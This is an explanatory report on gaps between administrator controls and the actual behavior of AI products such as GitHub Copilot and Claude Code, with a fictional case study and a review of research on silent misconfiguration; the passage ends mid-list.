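# Gaps between administrator controls and actual AI system behavior

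## What is a gap between a setting and an AI system's behavior?

A gap exists when an AI product, or the vendor behind it, does something that an administrator believes a setting prevents. Companies, schools and public bodies that give their staff AI products usually restrict what those products may do through settings, also called controls. An administrator can mark certain files as off limits, switch a feature off, forbid the vendor to train its models on the organization's data, or set a date after which the vendor must delete conversations.

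The general problem is older than AI assistants. In *Your Security Policy is What??*, Bishop and Peisert described a frequent and large disconnect between the security policy an organization states and the one its computers enforce. For instance, an institution may ban unencrypted connections while its own servers still accept them. That institution at least owns the servers. With an AI product, the vendor runs most of the system and keeps adding to it, so the administrator who chose a setting controls neither the software that must apply it nor the number of places where it has to work.

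### How an organization governs an AI product

When an organization buys a cloud service, the vendor creates a tenant for it, a separate account with its own users and data. Microsoft describes a tenant of Microsoft 365, its office suite, as a dedicated instance distinct from other customers' instances. The administrator manages the tenant through an admin console, a set of web pages with a switch or form for each setting. Employees use the AI product on several surfaces: a code editor, a command line, a website, a mobile app, or a background agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision.

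Users of Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, fall under the policies of the organization that supplies their license. According to GitHub, if an employee holds licenses from two organizations in the same enterprise and only one has switched a feature off, the less restrictive setting usually applies. If the licenses come from two separate enterprises, the stricter setting almost always applies. An administrator who knows the organization's setting can therefore still be wrong about whether a particular employee has the feature.

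Settings can also fail to reach a session that signs in under a different organization. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes its centrally managed settings from the organization that owns the session's sign-in credential. A key from Anthropic's developer console belongs to a different organization from the customer's main claude.ai account. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* warns that an automated build job using such a key never receives the settings chosen in the main account.

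Other settings are attached to the content itself. A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email, which other software is meant to act on. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a rule that stops marked or sensitive content from reaching a given service. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into the office suite, an administrator can write a DLP policy that names a label. Copilot then leaves the content of items with that label out of its answers, though it may still list them as citations. According to Microsoft, the rule does not cover calendar invites or emails sent before January 1, 2025, it does not scan files that users upload into a prompt, and a change to it may not take effect for up to four hours.

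Data-use opt-outs and retention limits govern the vendor's own conduct. An opt-out bars the vendor from using the organization's data for some purpose, such as model training, and a retention limit sets how long the vendor may keep the data. The vendor carries out both inside its own systems, so the administrator can see little beyond the settings themselves.

Audit logs, an organization's records of events, come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. One kind records changes to settings. Anthropic's, for example, lists the account and device behind each change and refers to the old and new values. The other kind records AI activity, such as which files an assistant opened. A log of settings changes can prove that someone turned on a restriction in March, but it contains no evidence of what the AI product did in April.

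### Enforcement points

A setting is a stored value. It has no effect until an enforcement point, a piece of software, reads it and blocks or allows an action. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *policy enforcement point*, defines this as the mechanism that "actually protects" a resource. A second NIST entry, *PEP*, distinguishes it from the policy decision point, which determines whether a request should go through. The two can run on different machines. In a code editor, for example, the Copilot extension retrieves the administrator's list of excluded files from GitHub's server and applies the exclusions itself. A surface without an enforcement point behaves as if nobody had chosen the setting.

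The result can vary even within one vendor's products, as Claude Code shows. An administrator can send a policy from the claude.ai console or install it on each laptop with device-management software. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, sessions in the terminal and in code editors can read either source. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud servers can't read files on the laptop, so their policy has to come from the console. Cowork, an agent in the desktop app that works on a user's folders, runs on Claude Code but never fetches the console's policy. By default, it reads the laptop's policy when it runs on the user's machine. If the administrator requires Cowork to run inside a full virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, it can't read the laptop's policy either. The virtual machine is meant to contain the agent, but requiring it also means that the organization's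 other rules no longer reach the agent, except for restrictions on plugin sources, which claude.ai applies separately.

An enforcement point also needs the right information. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, explains that the component enforcing DLP rules for Copilot looked up each file's label through the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services. A file on a laptop's disk has no such address, so the component could not apply the rules to it, even if it was labeled. To remedy this, Microsoft had the program on the user's machine supply the label directly.

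### Three sets of cases

Sorting gaps requires a unit, and the natural one is the case: a particular user, surface, action and piece of content at a particular time. An engineer's background agent opening a price list on Tuesday is one case. For opt-outs and retention limits, the action is the vendor's use or storage of data. Any setting then defines three sets:

- **B**, the cases the administrator *believes* the setting blocks;
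- **D**, the cases the vendor *documents* the setting as blocking;
- **E**, the cases the software *actually* blocks.

The administrator's real exposure is B \ E, the cases that belong to B but not to E. It has two parts:

B \ E = ((B \ D) \ E) ∪ ((B ∩ D) \ E)

The first part consists of coverage gaps, cases in B that the vendor never included in D and that the software does not block. For example, GitHub's *Supported surfaces for policies* states in a note that the policy "Copilot can search the web" does not affect the company's cloud agent, which can access the internet. An administrator who turns the policy off might still suppose that Copilot can no longer go online. The second part consists of enforcement failures, cases in D but not in E, such as the fault that let Microsoft 365 Copilot process emails labeled confidential.

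In a coverage gap, the software works as the vendor describes, so the administrator has to find another control or accept the risk. In an enforcement failure, the vendor needs to fix the software. Sometimes the software happens to block a case that the vendor never promised to block. There is no gap at that point, but the next release could remove that protection and open a coverage gap without the vendor breaking any commitment.

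A scope change occurs when the vendor alters D while B stays the same. If D₀ is the old scope and D₁ the new one, the administrator used to be right about the cases in (B ∩ D₀) \ D₁. These cases become coverage gaps once the software stops blocking them, but the administrator could not have prevented them by reading carefully when first choosing the setting. Vendors also widen D, as GitHub did in September 2026 when it extended its file exclusions to two more surfaces, announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*.

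A logging gap is a gap in the evidence. Let L be the cases that the organization's audit records capture. An investigator working from those records can find only (B \ E) ∩ L and will miss any case outside L, whether it arose from missing coverage, a fault or a change of scope. If a search finds nothing, there may have been no such cases, or they may all have been outside L.

Earlier security research used similar divisions. *A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) presents a hierarchy by the researcher Carlson with four levels: what an organization ideally intends, what a computer system can feasibly express, what its configuration allows, and what is possible on the running system, including through its flaws. In the paper's example, an employee leaves, and the ideal policy is that she loses all access. The feasible policy is that someone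 disables her main account after the personnel department notifies them. The configuration disables that account's password and remote login. If she had already set up a program that emails company data to her private address every night, it keeps running, even though everyone involved followed instructions.

B resembles the top of this hierarchy and E the bottom. In the departing-employee example, the company writes its own rules and configures its own machines, so it can make the levels match again. With a cloud AI product, however, the vendor writes and revises D, which is in the middle.

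Gaps can also run in the other direction. *Automated fixing of access policy implementation in Industrial Networked Systems* (2017) formally defines both directions: actions that the policy allows but the system does not enable, and permissions that the system grants though the policy forbids them. Users complain when a system wrongly blocks their work, but they seldom complain when it wrongly permits access, because to them the product is working.

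None of the three sets has an exact boundary. Two administrators may expect different things of the same switch, and documentation often leaves D vague. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. The documentation stated the default for only 40 percent of the 788 settings and actions counted, and for 19 percent of the opt-outs that a customer has to request from the company. The audit covers D but not E, because it did not examine whether the controls work. If a vendor's documentation does not address a case, it is safer to classify that case as outside D, because the vendor has made no commitment about it.

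### An invented company and its new agent

Suppose Marlow Valves, a fictional manufacturer, buys an AI assistant for its 300 employees. In March, its administrator uses the console to turn off training on company data, set retention to 90 days, and exclude a folder named Pricing, which holds confidential bids. At this point, the assistant is only a chat window. The vendor documents that all three settings apply to it, and they work.

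In June the vendor adds an agent. When an employee describes a job, the agent copies the project's files to a server, works on them for an hour and returns the result. The administrator changes nothing. Her console still shows the same three settings, and she assumes they apply to the agent too.

The chat window's code has a check that skips excluded folders, but the agent has no such check. Because of this coverage gap, which the vendor mentions on the agent's help page, the agent copies Pricing along with everything else.

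The vendor does promise that the training opt-out covers the agent. But its engineers have built a new store for the agent's transcripts, and the program that collects training data from this store doesn't check the customer's choice, so Marlow's transcripts go into the next training run. This is an enforcement failure, and nothing Marlow could have read would have revealed it.

A gap in the retention setting develops more slowly. Until June, the 90-day limit covered both conversations and the summaries of company files that the assistant keeps to answer faster. The agent needed a longer memory, so the vendor moved those summaries into a new category, workspace memory, which lasts until someone deletes it, and updated the help page. The console still shows "90 days," but the limit no longer covers the summaries, even though nobody changed the setting.

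| Case | In B? | In D? | In E? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window reads the Pricing folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | The control works |
| Agent reads the Pricing folder | Yes | No | No | Coverage gap |
| Vendor trains on the agent's transcripts | Yes | Yes | No | Enforcement failure |
| Vendor keeps file summaries past day 90 | Yes | Until June | Until June | Scope change |

In September, a competitor undercuts one of Marlow's bids by a suspiciously small margin. The administrator searches the audit log for the Pricing folder and finds no entries since March. The log lists every file opened through the chat window, but for the agent it lists only when each job began and ended, so she can't tell whether the agent has opened or copied the folder.

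Kochar and colleagues built a working model of an event much like Marlow's June. In one of their eight prototypes, a user of a productivity assistant agrees to file access and web search. Six months later, an update adds two tools without asking, one that sends email and one that tracks behavior in the background. With no further safeguard, the assistant could call both as soon as the update shipped. The researchers then added a check that compares every tool call with a dated version of what the user had agreed to, and the new tools stayed off until the user approved them. The prototype shows that a product can treat new features as outside an old consent by default, which brings E closer to B without anyone rereading a help page. It does not show how often commercial products let new tools run without fresh consent.

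### When a gap is silent

A gap is silent if it produces no error, warning or notice that the administrator would normally see. Small design decisions determine whether a gap is silent. For example, the data-platform company Snowflake has a command-line AI tool that reads an organization's policy from a file. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, if the file is malformed, the tool falls back on restrictive settings and displays an error banner. If the file is missing, the tool runs unmanaged on the user's own defaults, so a laptop that the rollout missed behaves exactly like one that nobody meant to manage.

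Who receives the warning also matters. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code on a new machine fails to download the organization's settings, it ordinarily continues without them and tells the developer. The administrator learns of the failure only if the developer reports it. Anthropic also says that when two policy sources compete on one machine, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranked one and gives no warning about the one it skips, though a status command will name it. Someone who already suspects a silent gap like this can easily find it.

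Vendors can reasonably object to calling documented limits silent, since they published the limits and a professional who configures a security control should read the instructions. Sometimes the disclosure is hard to miss. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* at one time had a note about unsupported surfaces directly above the first step, so an administrator who skipped it could hardly accuse the company of concealment.

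Disclosing a gap on a help page doesn't ensure that administrators know about it, because they may not reread the page after a change. Marlow's administrator read the page in March, three months before the agent existed, and had no reason to go back. The console, which she does check, shows the exclusion as on. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* restates a rule that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, that the interface for a policy should match the user's mental model of the protection. A switch that reads "on" when the exclusion doesn't apply on one surface breaks that rule, even if the help page is accurate.

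A documented limit can therefore be disclosed and still be silent. Disclosure matters to whether the vendor misled anyone, but an administrator may still be unlikely to find out about a silent limit before something goes wrong. The vendor can fix this by stating the limit beside the switch. Some consoles already include similar information. For example, a few Copilot policies apply to everyone who uses an enterprise's repositories, including people without a license from that enterprise, and GitHub highlights this in the policy description.

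## What does research on misconfiguration show about settings that fail silently?

Most research on silent failures is about server software, such as databases and web servers, because researchers can read its source code and run it repeatedly. In this research, misconfiguration means that a setting has the wrong value or has no effect on what the program does. The cause is usually a mistake by the person who runs the server. The administrator of a hosted AI product may not have made a mistake, which limits how far these studies apply.

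### Settings that a program changes or ignores

In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) deliberately gave bad settings to one commercial and six open-source server programs. They generated these settings with SPEX, a tool they built to infer from source code what each setting requires. A developer first adds a few lines that show SPEX where the program stores its settings, and SPEX then follows each value through the code. For example, SPEX infers that a value must be a file path if the code passes it to a function that opens files, and it infers a value's permitted range from the fixed numbers the code compares it with.

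SPEX also detects when one setting depends on another. In the PostgreSQL database, for example, the commit_siblings setting does nothing while the fsync setting is off. SPEX inferred 3,800 constraints for more than 2,500 settings, and in most cases over 90 percent of them were correct.

A second component then writes a configuration file that violates one of these constraints, starts the program, runs the program's own tests and searches the logs for a message that identifies the faulty setting. The researchers counted the absence of such a message as a bad reaction.

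| Reaction to the bad setting | Cases | Developers confirmed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes or hangs | 26 | 21 |
| Program exits without identifying the setting | 35 | 9 |
| A function fails without identifying the setting | 83 | 13 |
| Program silently changes the setting | 378 | 317 |
| Program silently ignores the setting | 221 | 4 |
| Total | 743 | 364 |

In 599 of the 743 cases, or 81 percent, the program passed its tests with the bad setting and gave no useful message about it. The directory server OpenLDAP changed an index length of 300 to 255, a limit that its manual did not mention. The web proxy Squid treated on/off settings as off unless the value was "on," so an administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" turned the setting off.

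The 81 percent is a share of bad reactions to errors that the researchers invented, so it does not show how often real settings fail. They also examined 392 past cases from users of four of the systems and estimated that SPEX could have prevented 24 to 38 percent, depending on the system. In another 18 to 38 percent, the setting was valid but did not do what the user intended. A further 8 to 26 percent arose from the way separate programs were configured to work together, which a tool that reads one program's code cannot detect.

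Developers confirmed or fixed 84 percent of the cases in which a program silently changed a setting, but under 2 percent of those in which it silently ignored one. Part of the difference may come from the effort required. Squid's developers, who accounted for 173 of the 317 cases, improved the code that reads their configuration file. But some developers also rejected reports on principle, replying that the manual covered the point or that anyone who adjusts such values reads the code. The manual for the database MySQL had 4,502 pages at the time. AI vendors make much the same argument when they point to a help page.

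### Settings that another setting cancels

*Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis* (Zhang, Piskac and colleagues, 2021) focuses on settings that have no effect. In one example, a user configuring the Apache web server wanted to admit visitors from one country, except those who came through certain proxy servers there. One line allowed the country, another denied the proxies, and a third made Apache process denials first and permissions second. Each proxy matched both rules, so the permission overrode the denial and the proxies got in, just as they would have without the deny rule.

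The researchers collected 48 such problems from two question-and-answer sites, 27 of them about Apache. In 19 of the Apache cases, the user got no message at all, and none of the messages in the other eight helped. About three quarters of the Apache cases came from interactions between settings. They then built ConfigX, a checker that works out these interactions from source code. It found more than 2,200 silent misconfigurations in 457 configuration files, an average of nearly five per file.

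The forum sample is biased as a sample of silent failures. The researchers searched for words such as "silent," which partly explains why so few cases came with a message, and they looked for posts about a missing feature or behavior. Users seldom complain about access that a system wrongly permits, so such collections probably undercount deny rules that have no effect, which are the failures that matter most for restrictions on AI products.

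### Too many settings, and defaults nobody chose

An administrator can also miss a bad setting because there are so many to watch. Hadoop MapReduce, a data-processing system, had 17 settings in its first release in 2006 and 173 by late 2013. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) examined how people use such settings. Their main source was a commercial storage system with 412 settings, for which they had the choices of every customer on one version, many thousands in all. They compared these with 168 Apache and 260 MySQL configurations.

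Depending on the system, only 6.1 to 16.7 percent of settings had been changed from their defaults by a majority of users. In the storage system, 54.1 percent of settings had each been changed by fewer than 1 percent of customers. The researchers also studied 620 problems that users had reported. Of the 332 configuration errors with enough detail to classify, 137 occurred because someone had wrongly left a default in place. That share ranged from 17.5 percent for Apache to 53.3 percent for MySQL. In one Hadoop case, the default location for data was a temporary folder, and a dozen machines lost their data when they restarted.

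A default left in place is easy to overlook because the administrator never made a decision that anyone could review. The researchers say their data cannot show whether fewer settings would mean fewer errors, though they expect simplification to help.

### Errors that wait for a setting's first use

Some wrong settings produce no error message until months later. A server reads many settings when it starts, so mistakes in those usually show up at once. Other settings matter only in special situations, such as a backup or a hardware failure. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call mistakes in these settings latent configuration errors.

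The team read the code behind 182 settings that govern reliability, availability and maintenance in six widely used systems. For 37 of those settings (20 percent), startup could miss an error. The researchers confirmed each case by introducing an error and then creating the situation that would trigger it. For example, in the distributed file system HDFS, they entered faulty instructions for switching to a backup server, started the system normally, and then killed the main server to see whether the backup took over.

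Latent errors tend to do more damage than other configuration errors. At one storage company, they made up 47.6 percent of customers' configuration problems but 75 percent of the high-severity ones. In one case, a Squid administrator entered the path of a program that did not exist. Squid needed the program only when it rotated its logs, after days of running normally. The system then hung for more than seven hours, and diagnosis took 48 hours.

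To catch such errors early, the researchers wrote PCHECK, a tool that imitates at startup what the program will later do with each setting. It detected over 75 percent of 58 real latent errors. It cannot flag a setting that the relevant code never reads, because there is no later use to imitate.

### What operators say

The studies so far examined programs and problem reports. In *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) asked operators, the people who run the systems. They interviewed six in an online chat and then analyzed survey answers from 221, nearly half of them in Germany. The results are the participants' opinions about causes, and because the participants volunteered, their opinions may not be typical of the profession.

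Of the 221 operators, 170 acknowledged having misconfigured something in a way that affected security. When the researchers listed specific mistakes, such as missing updates or faulty firewall rules, the number rose to 196. Only 68 said that one of their own misconfigurations had led to a security incident. The researchers take this as a sign that many more remain undiscovered. This is consistent with the interviews, in which operators said they found misconfigurations through an incident, through an audit or by accident. One was looking for something else on a shared drive when he found files that should not have been there.

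Among operators, 79 percent said a lack of knowledge had contributed to misconfigurations they had encountered, 77 percent cited one person having sole responsibility, and 73 percent cited insufficient quality assurance. Use of defaults was the most common technical factor, which agrees with the data on storage customers. Knowledge, staffing and quality assurance depend more on the organization than on the software, so there is little reason to expect these problems to ease when a company buys an AI product instead of running a server.

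More experienced operators also trusted their tools less. On a scale from −2 to +2, operators with less than a year's experience gave an average rating of +0.4 to the statement that they trusted all their tools and equipment, while those with more than 20 years averaged −1.0.

### Counting misconfigurations from outside

Some misconfigurations are visible to anyone on the internet. Dietrich and colleagues cite an early 2015 count of more than 40,000 MongoDB databases that anyone could read without a password, including one that held millions of Mexican voting records. The owners presumably hadn't noticed, but outsiders could count the databases by trying to connect to them.

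Testers of web applications also find misconfiguration often. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by the nonprofit foundation OWASP, ranks misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021. Security firms and other contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, and 3.00 percent of those tested had at least one of the 16 weaknesses in the category. OWASP attributes the rise to software whose behavior increasingly depends on configuration.

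The ranking weighs how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm results, as well as how often it occurs. Cryptographic failures therefore rank fourth, although they appeared in 3.80 percent of applications. The data also come largely from automated tests, which find only what someone has learned to test for. OWASP says that failures of logging and alerting, which practitioners voted onto the list, "will always be underrepresented in the data." Settings that look correct but have no effect may be undercounted for the same reason.

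### Newer studies of cloud and agent settings

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that access settings still account for much of the misconfiguration problem. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) analyzed 316 Stack Exchange questions about securing systems and found that misconfiguration was a major difficulty, particularly in access control. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorted 2,613 posts about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Access and privileges were the largest category, at 23.8 percent. Both studies counted questions, so, like the Apache sample, they are biased toward problems that somebody noticed.

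Research on AI agents has mostly examined their configuration files. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) scanned 2,660 setups for coding agents and found that 409 of them (15.4 percent) connected the agent to an outside tool without fixing the tool's version, gave the agent broad advance approval to run commands, or did both. When the version isn't fixed, a later version of the tool could arrive without review.

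The study also shows how easily a check of settings can go wrong. The researchers compared their scanner with a separate mechanical audit, and the results agreed. But both had applied a documented exception to a permission rule incorrectly, and the counts changed once the researchers corrected the error. Two tools that share a wrong assumption can produce matching results, so an auditor has to know how a particular version of the agent applies a permission in order to interpret it.

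*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined a looser form of control, the files in which developers write instructions for coding agents in ordinary language. It found at least one of five common mistakes in 91 of 100 such files. The study inspected the files and not the agents' behavior, so it does not show how often agents disobeyed. But nothing enforces these instructions, so an agent may fail to follow even a perfectly written one.

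### How far the findings apply to hosted AI products

None of these studies measured how often settings fail in hosted AI assistants, so their percentages cannot be used to estimate that rate. *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026), which studies AI systems that retrieve documents before answering, similarly warns that findings from traditional software may not apply directly to these systems.

The reasons settings fail silently carry over more easily to AI systems. When Claude Code skips a lower-ranked policy without a warning, a valid restriction has no effect, as with Apache's overruled deny rule. The same thing can happen on GitHub, which usually applies the less restrictive of two organizations' settings, but there the settings may come from different administrators who may not know about each other's choices.

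AI controls can also fail long after an administrator sets them. A 90-day retention limit has nothing to delete until day 90, so a trial in the first month cannot show whether it works. A file exclusion may go untested until an AI feature first tries to open an excluded file.

The largest difference is that Marlow's administrator entered three correct values, so any tool that checked them would have approved them. The closest cases in the server studies are those in which a setting broke no rule but did not do what the user intended, and SPEX could not have prevented them. For high-risk cloud services, *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends commercial tools that watch for drift from an approved baseline. These tools would also have found nothing wrong, because Marlow's settings never changed.

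Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that, in cloud services that companies run themselves, checking only a setting's value misses changes that make the code fail. They proposed a new type of test to catch these changes. A company that runs its own service can test its code this way, but an AI vendor's customer can usually test only the product's behavior.

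SPEX, ConfigX and PCHECK all need the program's code, so a customer can't run them on a hosted assistant, but the vendor could. The vendor could also give outside researchers access without making the code public. A storage company did this for the 2013 study by Xu and colleagues, sharing its private code and test cases, and the researchers found 164 bad reactions in its product, 157 of them silent.

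Without such cooperation, outsiders have much less evidence than they had with the open databases. Anyone could find those by connecting to them, but if an assistant ignores a file exclusion, the evidence is inside one customer's tenant. If a vendor trains on data despite an opt-out, even the customer may see no sign of it. A low number of public reports is therefore weak evidence that these settings work.

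## Why do existing restrictions miss new AI features?

A new AI feature usually comes with its own code for opening files and taking actions. Existing restrictions don't affect that code until the vendor adds a check that enforces them. This is why Marlow's agent was able to copy the Pricing folder.

### Each way of running an agent needs its own check

Coding assistants are a good example of the mechanism because their vendors document it in detail. An agent in a code editor runs on a harness, the software that gives the language model its context and tools and coordinates the work. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers an older harness called Local, a newer one called Copilot, and others built on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* advises administrators to test each policy in the harness their developers use, because the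 Copilot harness does not enforce every policy the way Local does.

Turning off the VS Code policy ChatAgentMode removes the Agent option from one menu and makes a separate Agents window unavailable. Developers can still start an agent from another menu by choosing the Copilot harness. Microsoft states that the policy is "not a blanket restriction on agent sessions," but an administrator who knows only its name could easily assume it blocks all agents.

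A policy can also apply to two harnesses but be less strict in one of them. Administrators can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. In the Local harness, the developer must then approve each use of the tool. In the Copilot harness, the same mark only removes the option to allow everything for the session, so an approval the developer saved earlier in the session can still let the tool run.

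Building the same check several times takes work. Copilot long had a separate harness for the JetBrains family of code editors. In Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for JetBrains is moving to Copilot CLI* (2026), the product manager Ji Dong wrote that new capabilities therefore reached JetBrains later and that the team had an extra layer to keep in sync. Dong was writing about features, but restrictions also have to be built and kept in sync for each harness.

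A vendor can avoid the gap by keeping a feature off until the feature can enforce the customer's rules. Microsoft does this with the Claude and Codex harnesses, which cannot enforce the managed settings an enterprise sends to Copilot. If an organization has any such settings, even an empty list of rules, VS Code disables both harnesses by default. Since version 1.147, an administrator can make an exception for a harness, but Microsoft warns that its sessions then run without those controls.

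This safeguard depends on managed settings. File exclusions do not count as managed settings because administrators configure them separately on GitHub, so an organization that relied on exclusions alone would not trigger the block.

### GitHub's content exclusion

GitHub's content exclusion setting keeps Copilot from using chosen files. An administrator lists the files by name or path, such as "secrets.json" or everything in a folder called scripts. In the features the setting covers, Copilot offers no suggestions inside those files, does not use their contents for suggestions elsewhere or for chat answers, and skips them in code reviews.

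Even there, according to GitHub, the editor may pass along indirect information from an excluded file, such as the definition of a function that other files use. Exclusions also do not apply to symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere, or to repositories on remote file systems. Coverage can also depend on the editor's version. Microsoft's *Admin controls for GitHub Copilot* states that Visual Studio 17.11 applies the rules in a project's main repository but not in repositories nested inside it.

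GitHub's content exclusion setting has lagged behind Copilot's features from the start. *Copilot Content Exclusion is now available in Public Beta* (2023) describes a beta that covered only code completion in VS Code, with support for Copilot Chat and other editors to "shortly follow." Exclusions also covered chat by the time GitHub made them generally available in November 2024. On January 23, 2025, GitHub announced a preview that extended them to Copilot on the GitHub website.

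By March 6, 2025, GitHub was announcing improvements to agent mode in VS Code, which lets Copilot edit files and run a project's build tasks. Exclusions also did not apply to agent mode or to two later products, the server-based coding agent (now called the cloud agent) and Copilot CLI, a command-line agent.

GitHub gives no reason for these limits in its notes on them, but the most likely reason is that agents access files differently. For an ordinary suggestion or chat answer, the editor gathers text to send with the request, and the Copilot extension can leave out excluded files at that point. An agent chooses files as it works and may open them with a search tool or a terminal command, which the extension's filter does not cover.

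There is little public evidence of what happened in practice. In *GitHub Copilot's Content Exclusion*, Oleg relays a user's report that the cloud agent could access every file in a folder the user had excluded. The account is secondhand, but it matches the limit GitHub documented.

### How the documentation changed

GitHub has two main help pages on exclusions, one explaining the concept and one giving setup instructions. In July 2025, the concept page had a note that exclusions did not work in the Edit and Agent modes of VS Code. A reader could have inferred that they worked in those modes in other editors.

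On September 25, 2025, GitHub released Copilot CLI as a public preview. In the documentation changes that announced the CLI, GitHub also added a note to the setup page saying that the coding agent and agent mode did not support exclusions. The note did not mention the CLI at first, but GitHub had added the CLI to the note by late October.

That month, a Microsoft employee proposed copying the fuller setup note to the concept page (queuedecay, 2025, *Clarify content exclusion support in Copilot modes*). A GitHub documentation writer replied that the additional information had "no apparent relevance to the subject," but offered to reconsider if there was an engineering reason to include it. They settled on adding three words, "and other editors," to the existing note. The revised note reads better, but an administrator who saw only the concept page would not have learned that content exclusion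 did not cover the CLI or the coding agent.

By January 2026, the user Nils-W had found a third version. In *Clarify and consolidate documentation for content exclusions*, Nils-W pointed to a Microsoft page stating that agent mode could not access excluded files, at least in Visual Studio. Nils-W also dragged an excluded file into the VS Code chat window in ask, edit and agent modes. Each time, Copilot answered that no context was attached.

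The test checked only whether a user could give Copilot an excluded file, so it does not necessarily contradict GitHub's notes. An agent that searched for the file might still have opened it.

In April 2026, GitHub's setup page for content exclusion listed the CLI, the cloud agent and agent mode as not covered. By August 3, GitHub had removed the cloud agent from that list and kept the other two. The removal alone doesn't confirm that the cloud agent is now covered, so administrators should rely on the entry for content exclusion and the cloud agent in GitHub's separate table of policies by surface, and confirm it with a test.

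### How long each feature went without coverage

On September 2, 2026, GitHub announced that the CLI and the Copilot app, its desktop program for working with agents, now applied exclusions. The CLI had been generally available since February 25, according to GitHub's documentation changelog. For the app, the table uses the earliest date by which Microsoft's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* mentioned it, so the app's actual lag may be longer.

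| Feature | Available | Exclusions apply | Days without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, from public preview | September 25, 2025 | September 2, 2026 | 342 |
| Copilot CLI, from general availability | February 25, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 189 |
| Copilot app | By May 28, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | At least 97 |
| Agent mode in editors | By March 6, 2025 | Still listed as uncovered on August 24, 2026 | At least 536 |

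Customers might expect a preview to lack controls. The 189 days are harder to excuse, because vendors normally use general availability to signal that a product is ready for everyday business use.

It is less clear whether agent mode in editors now applies exclusions. GitHub's September announcement covers only the app and the CLI. Two days later, GitHub announced that the Copilot harness was generally available in JetBrains editors. By late October, VS Code also ran agents on it by default, according to the release notes in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The CLI and the app use the same harness, so if GitHub built the exclusion check into it, the check may work in the editors too.

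That is only an inference, because Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* cautions that products that share software may not have the same tools or permissions. If their organization permits it, developers can also keep using the Local harness until Microsoft removes it in February 2027. It is therefore safer for administrators to assume that existing restrictions do not cover agent mode, especially in Local sessions, until GitHub states otherwise.

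A developer would have trouble telling whether exclusion rules cover the Copilot surface they are using. In October 2024, Microsoft described a message that appears under a Copilot response when the rules have kept files out of it. The message does not appear on an uncovered surface, but it is also absent on a covered one when the request involves no excluded files.

### Which policies reach which surfaces

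GitHub publishes a table showing whether each of nine policies, including content exclusion, applies to each of eight surfaces, for a total of 72 combinations. In June 2026, the table had seven surfaces and 63 combinations. Adding the Copilot app therefore raised the question of whether each of the nine policies covered it, even for a customer who had changed nothing.

GitHub explains that the table shows whether a policy applies to a surface, not whether the surface has the function in question. If a policy does not apply, the surface may lack the function, or it may have the function with nothing to restrict it. The cloud agent is an example of the second case, because the web search policy does not affect its internet access. The policy's name describes an outcome, but the policy controls only some of the features that can produce it.

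Another policy took effect in some editions of a product before others. In September 2025, GitHub began to let organizations restrict which outside tools Copilot could use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) explains that the preview edition of VS Code enforced the organization's list from the start, while the regular edition only displayed it. Developers using the regular edition could therefore still connect to tools that were not on the list.

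GitHub scheduled enforcement in the regular edition for October, and support in the coding agent and three other editors for October and November. It also disclosed that the first version checked only the identifier of a tool running on the developer's machine, not the command that started it. Customers at least had dates to plan around, unlike when GitHub first disclosed that agents ignored exclusions.

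### Whom a policy binds

Even where a policy covers a surface, it may not apply to everyone who works there, because most GitHub policies apply only to people who get their license from the enterprise. If an enterprise switches off "Enable Copilot cloud agent" for its own license holders, a contractor with a personal Copilot plan could still use the agent in the enterprise's repositories. The enterprise can prevent this with a second policy, "Block Copilot cloud agent," which applies to everyone in those repositories.

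GitHub has separate policies for third-party agents such as Claude and Codex, so disabling the Copilot cloud agent doesn't automatically disable them.

Content exclusions have three levels, each with its own reach:

- Rules for a repository apply to every Copilot user in the enterprise who works on it.
- Rules for an organization apply only to people whose license comes from that organization.
- Rules for an enterprise apply to all its Copilot users.

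GitHub's *Copilot content exclusions now available for enterprise admins* (2024) explains that an organization's exclusion rules had applied to every user in the enterprise. Once an enterprise administrator set rules at the new enterprise level, the organization's existing rules would apply only to its own license holders. An enterprise administrator who added a restriction could therefore narrow one that an organization administrator had already set.

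When two organizations in the same enterprise license the same person, the less restrictive setting usually wins, and GitHub's full list shows how often. Of the 18 policies that GitHub lists, 14 follow the least restrictive organization. They include web search, MCP servers, agent mode, the CLI and the cloud agent. The other four follow the most restrictive one:

- access to Copilot usage data through GitHub's programming interface;
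- indexing of repositories hosted outside GitHub;
- suggestions that match public code;
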